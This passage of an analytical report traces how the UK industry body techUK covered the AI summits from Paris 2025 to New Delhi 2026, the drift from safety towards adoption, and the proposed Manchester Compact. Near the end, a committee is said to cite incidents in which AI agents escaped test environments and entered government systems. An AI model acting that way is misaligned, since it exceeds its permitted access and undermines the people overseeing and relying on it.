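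Britain's reasons were mostly different. Vance was worried about too much regulation, while the British government complained that the declaration was not clear enough and had too little on security. The declaration regulates nothing, so Vance's speech may explain the administration's general attitude better than its objection to this text.

### How techUK reported the refusal

News of the refusal broke on the day of techUK's panels in London, where Clark gave the closing remarks at the AI Fringe. techUK's report of 12 February relayed her comments on computing power, AI Growth Zones and a new AI Energy Council. Clark also noted the success of the Tech7 meetings and of the embassy events that techUK supported. The report does not mention the refusal, although she defended it to journalists that same day. techUK concluded that the AI community was "moving from conversation to concrete action".

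techUK did report the refusal in *What were the outcomes of the Paris AI Action Summit?*, an article on four developments. The first is the International AI Safety Report, the work of 96 experts on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how to reduce them. The second is Current AI, a public interest project with an initial $400 million, and the third is a coalition of 91 partners on AI's environmental impact. The fourth is the declaration. techUK noted that the US and the UK had not signed it, then summarised its contents. It did not give either government's reasons, and it did not approve or criticise the decision.

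The one sentence on the subject is also misleading. techUK wrote that "other countries in attendance signed the agreement", which most readers would take to mean all the others. But *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement*, from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, puts attendance at more than 90 countries besides Australia, and techUK itself wrote of nearly a hundred. There were 58 signatories, so some 30 or more countries besides Britain and the US attended without signing. techUK made the two look more isolated than they were, though they were still the most conspicuous non-signatories.

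Web and news searches found no other techUK comment on the refusal. The BBC, Computer Weekly and Tech Monitor all reported British reactions without quoting the association. It may have kept its view private, its members may have disagreed, or it may have thought the declaration unimportant, so its silence is not evidence that it supported or opposed the government.

UKAI, a rival trade body that represents AI businesses, did take a side. Its chief executive, Tim Flagg, told the BBC that it "cautiously welcomes" Britain's refusal to sign as a sign that ministers would look for more pragmatic solutions and keep working closely with American partners. Flagg worried about how to reconcile environmental responsibility with the industry's growing need for energy. The government did not state this as an objection, and Britain had joined the sustainability coalition at the same summit.

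Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, took the opposite view. In *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025), the charity's head of AI, Andrew Dudfield, warned that Britain risked undercutting its "hard-won credibility" as a leader in safe and trustworthy AI. He wanted ministers to do more about AI-generated misinformation. The risk to information was one of the few dangers the declaration named, so Full Fact had more reason than most safety groups to want Britain to sign.

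Mike Bracken of the consultancy Public Digital told Computer Weekly that summits matter when they produce institutions and money, and that Current AI and the sustainability coalition were far more important than the communiqué. techUK's article gives much more space to those two projects than to the refusal to sign, but techUK did not make Bracken's argument.

### The missing deadline

The Paris summit was also the deadline for the safety frameworks that 16 companies had promised at Seoul. techUK did not mention this in its preview, its outcomes article or its five daily reports, though it had several opportunities. The preview mentions the themes of the Seoul summit. The outcomes article notes that the declaration refers to Seoul, but omits that the signatories took note of the voluntary commitments made there. On 7 February, the British government added more companies to the commitments,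 but techUK's report for that day instead praised the OECD's new system for voluntary reporting.

techUK's articles on the summit therefore gave readers no sign that there was anything to check, although some of the companies due to publish were its own members.

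## The shift from safety to opportunity, up to 2026

### AISI's new name

Three days after the Paris summit ended, Technology Secretary Peter Kyle announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name reflected a focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. But Kyle said its work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had concentrated on security from the start.

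Kyle explained this more fully ten days later in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science and technology committee. He said DSIT would deal with bias through other programmes, including its work on AI assurance. Kyle (2025) also warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misused them. The government was therefore still concerned about losing control of advanced AI, which many people would call a safety problem.

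Critics disagreed about whether the change went too far or not far enough. Rachovitsa argued in *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* that Britain had turned away from AI safety in 2025 to align itself with Washington. The institute had replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience" in its public materials, and Britain and the US had tried and failed to rename the international network of safety institutes. However, Britain continued to co-lead the network's joint tests after the US stopped taking part. The Center for Data Innovation complained in *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025) that the institute was still preoccupied with narrow risks. The center wanted an "AI Solutions Institute" to spread good practice in using the technology.

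Searches found no techUK comment on the renaming from February 2025, and the earliest remarks they found date from the association's Digital Ethics Summit that December. According to techUK's *Unpacking the Digital Ethics Summit 2025* (2025), Antony Walker listed the move from safety to security among the year's "semantic shifts" and praised the institute for continuing to evaluate frontier models. A panel that included people from the institute mostly concluded that the change was only semantic. But the panellists said that although talk of security makes risks more concrete for policymakers, it can draw attention away from the people whom AI errors harm.

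techUK's own programme page now has the heading "AI Safety and Security", which looks like an echo of the government's new name. There is no good evidence that it is one. The page carries a date nine months before the renaming. techUK has updated it since, but no earlier copy with a different heading has come to light. (The older techUK page, "AI Safety Summit", is at a different web address.) The text still refers to an "AI Safety program", much as techUK (2024) did in an article from the same month, and in February 2026 the manager of the programme still had "AI Safety" in her techUK job title.

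### The New Delhi summit

The next summit took place in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026, and 21 techUK member companies attended. On the last day, according to techUK's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026), the association held a panel on "rightsizing" governance with speakers from Mozilla, Cohere, the think tank Chatham House and NASSCOM, an Indian technology trade association. The panellists wanted countries to cooperate through compatible standards, shared infrastructure and training. Sue Daley spoke on a separate panel about AI and the workforce. techUK also released a joint report on cooperation between Britain and India, which grew out of a January meeting on investment, regulatory alignment and research.

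On 24 February, techUK (2026) published an article on the outcomes of the New Delhi summit. It opened by claiming that successive summits had moved the conversation "from existential risk to strategic deployment, from safety to competitive advantage". techUK described this shift without saying whether it approved. The description fits Seoul poorly, since techUK's article on that summit was mostly about risk. It is also an odd introduction to New Delhi, where the main diplomatic result was a promise to share the benefits of AI.

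More than 80 countries, including Britain, endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. techUK did not remark on the contrast with Paris. It read the declaration as rejecting the concentration of AI in a few powerful states or companies.

techUK passed on more criticism than it had after earlier summits. It noted that the Declaration had no binding means of enforcement, and that critics including Amnesty International thought the rhetoric went further than the commitments. It also reported complaints that the programme had put multinational companies on a par with governments, while civil society, workers' representatives and human rights defenders had no equivalent platform. In 2023 it had left similar complaints about Bletchley out of its article. techUK did not say whether it agreed with the critics.

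AI companies also made new voluntary promises, the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments. According to techUK, companies would share anonymised information on how people use AI and improve the testing of models in under-represented languages. Unlike the promises made at Seoul, neither requires a company to set a limit on severe risk or to stop developing a dangerous model. techUK told British firms that the new commitments might show where international standards were heading, but did not compare them with the Seoul ones.

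### The four articles compared

techUK published an article on outcomes after each of the four summits. The table counts the announcements that techUK presented as results of each summit. An announcement counts as a safety outcome if, as techUK described it, its main purpose was to understand, test or limit dangers from the behaviour or misuse of AI systems. This rule leaves out the environmental coalition launched in Paris.

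| Summit | Outcomes | Safety outcomes | techUK's overall verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | 6 | 4 | Approving, but "the proof will be in how" the agreements develop |
| Seoul, 2024 | 5 | 4 | Positive; the companies' promises are "a significant step" |
| Paris, 2025 | 4 | 1 | None |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 5 | 0 | Impressed by the scale; reports criticisms without answering them |

Two of the counts depend on borderline cases. The Bletchley figure would rise to five if it included the investment in supercomputers, which techUK tied only partly to safety. The New Delhi article has no list, so the five outcomes counted here are the Declaration, the new Indian-built models, Narendra Modi's ethical framework for AI, the companies' commitments and the investment pledges. techUK also called the International AI Safety Report an "output from the summit", and including it would make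 the count one in six.

The sharp drop after Seoul partly reflects what the summits produced. The International AI Safety Report allows a fairer comparison, because techUK presented one edition as a product of the Paris summit and another as a product of New Delhi. The Paris article put the report first and gave it a full paragraph, while the New Delhi article mentioned it in the second-to-last paragraph, as further reading. techUK called the report "brilliant" there and had already told members about the new edition on the day it came out, but it no longer treated the report as one of the main things to know about a summit.

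### Adoption, assurance and standards

By then, most of techUK's work on AI was about getting more organisations to use it. In its campaign "Seizing the AI Opportunity", described in *National AI Policy Summit 2025*, techUK claims that AI could add £550 billion to Britain's GDP by 2035 and promises to help the government carry out the AI Opportunities Action Plan. In January 2026, techUK (2026) held a conference on the plan's first year, with an emphasis on speed of delivery.

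The government held an AI Adoption Summit on 8 June 2026 as part of its effort to make Britain the fastest adopter of AI in the G7. It published plans for six sectors and announced a £1.1 billion programme for AI hardware, including £750 million for a new supercomputer. It also set up an AI Economics Institute, modelled on AISI, to study how AI affects jobs and productivity.

techUK's *Chancellor’s AI Adoption Summit and Government’s AI Adoption Package* (2026) welcomes the package and warns that its value will depend on delivery. techUK had a stake in the outcome. It had contributed to the plan for the digital sector, and had formed an AI Adoption Coalition with seven other industry bodies to share good practice and hold the government to its promises. The analysis treats risk mainly as something that can hold back adoption. In welcoming a new prize for employers, techUK wrote that there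 was no shortage of warnings about AI, but too few practical examples of using it well.

The analysis also states techUK's position on regulation more clearly than the association had after the 2024 King's Speech, referring to its "consistent call for regulatory clarity rather than new AI-specific regulation". The comment is about supervised trials in which companies test AI products and settle questions about existing rules with regulators. It does not mention a law on frontier models, but such a law would be hard to reconcile with that position.

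At the same summit, the government launched a consortium to build a recognised profession in AI assurance. BCS, the professional body for computing, chairs it, and techUK leads its Industry Advisory Group. In its first year, the consortium is to write a voluntary code of ethics, define the skills that assurance workers need, and work out what information they need from clients. A certification scheme may follow, probably starting with AI auditors. techUK says the British assurance market was worth over £1 billion in 2024 and could reach nearly £19 billion by 2035.

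Assurance is safety work, since it involves checking whether systems behave "safely, fairly and as intended", but most of it concerns products that ordinary organisations buy and use. A hospital, for example, might want evidence that a diagnostic tool works equally well for all its patients. This kind of checking matters to many more of techUK's members than testing whether a new model could help someone build a weapon.

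techUK's interest in standards is similar. After an international summit on AI standards in December 2025, techUK (2025) offered to support standards that promote "safety, trust and human rights" and preserve the conditions for innovation. It also explained the commercial benefit, which is that companies selling in several countries have lower compliance costs when standards converge.

### The Manchester Compact

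In late 2026 the government again put the dangers of frontier AI at the centre of its policy. On 30 November, Andy Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction. Burnham proposed an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", based on the principle that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims:

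- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents;
- independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks;
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

AISI would publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, and Burnham would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. The Budget had also set aside £500 million for frontier model testing, cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils.

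Searches found no techUK response to the Compact by early December, which means little so soon after the announcement. The third aim could bring business to assurance firms, while the second would mostly affect the large developers.

The closest thing to a response is the agenda for techUK's Digital Ethics Summit, held two days later, though techUK wrote the agenda before Burnham spoke. A year earlier, the association had reported a call to move from "predominantly risk-focused discourse" to bolder and more optimistic thinking. techUK's *Digital Ethics Summit 2026* (2026) has a more worried tone. It describes the summer's events as the "starkest demonstration yet" of the potential and power of advanced AI, and the opening panel was to discuss concerns about security, safety and human agency.

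Another panel was to discuss whether regulating frontier models was "the right lever to pull", or whether voluntary standards, testing facilities, talent and investment would serve Britain better. techUK left the question open. The day also included a conversation with the Swiss official responsible for the next AI summit, in Geneva in 2027, whose theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust".

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which had called for guardrails in November, shared techUK's belief that people will not adopt AI unless they trust it. But the committee thought that recent incidents, in which AI agents had escaped test environments and entered government systems, had already damaged that trust. It saw the lack of legal powers as part of the problem, whereas techUK had so far put its effort into voluntary assurance.

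### Why techUK's emphasis changed

One explanation is that techUK reported what each host government had put on the agenda. Britain held a summit about safety, and France dropped that word from the title. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* describes this as a move towards AI adoption. techUK's preview of the New Delhi summit, *AI Impact Summit* (2026), likewise follows India's description of the event as one about impact and inclusive growth. This explains much of the change in the table, because techUK could report safety agreements only where they existed.

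It does not explain techUK's wording or its work at home. The phrase "competitive advantage" does not fit India's message about shared benefits, and no foreign host asked techUK to campaign for AI adoption in Britain.

techUK may instead have been getting the wider agenda that its members wanted. Before Seoul they had pressed for talks on mutual recognition, as techUK (2024) reported, and the association kept returning to the subject. Its panel in New Delhi discussed compatible standards, and so did an adoption roundtable covered in techUK's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

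The agenda widened, but none of the four articles reports an agreement on mutual recognition, which techUK's members had asked for. After the New Delhi summit, techUK warned that AI governance was splitting into American, European and Global South blocs, which is close to the opposite of what an exporter would want. There is also no evidence that the members caused the agenda to widen. Their interests better explain why techUK was comfortable with the change than why it happened.

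The remaining possibility is that techUK followed British policy, which fits the timing well. After the government published its growth plan in January 2025, techUK built a campaign and a conference around it, and in June 2026 it took on several jobs in the adoption programme.

However, techUK had asked for a new AI strategy in March 2024, before Labour came to power, so techUK and the government may have influenced each other. techUK also did not copy every change in the government's language. Its 2026 agenda still refers in one place to the "AI Safety Institute", nearly two years after Kyle renamed it.

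The Manchester Compact will be a useful test of this explanation. If techUK mainly follows ministers, it should give much more attention to frontier safety during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The more anxious tone of its December agenda is probably not an early sign of this, because techUK wrote the agenda before Burnham's announcement and refers in it to the events of the summer.
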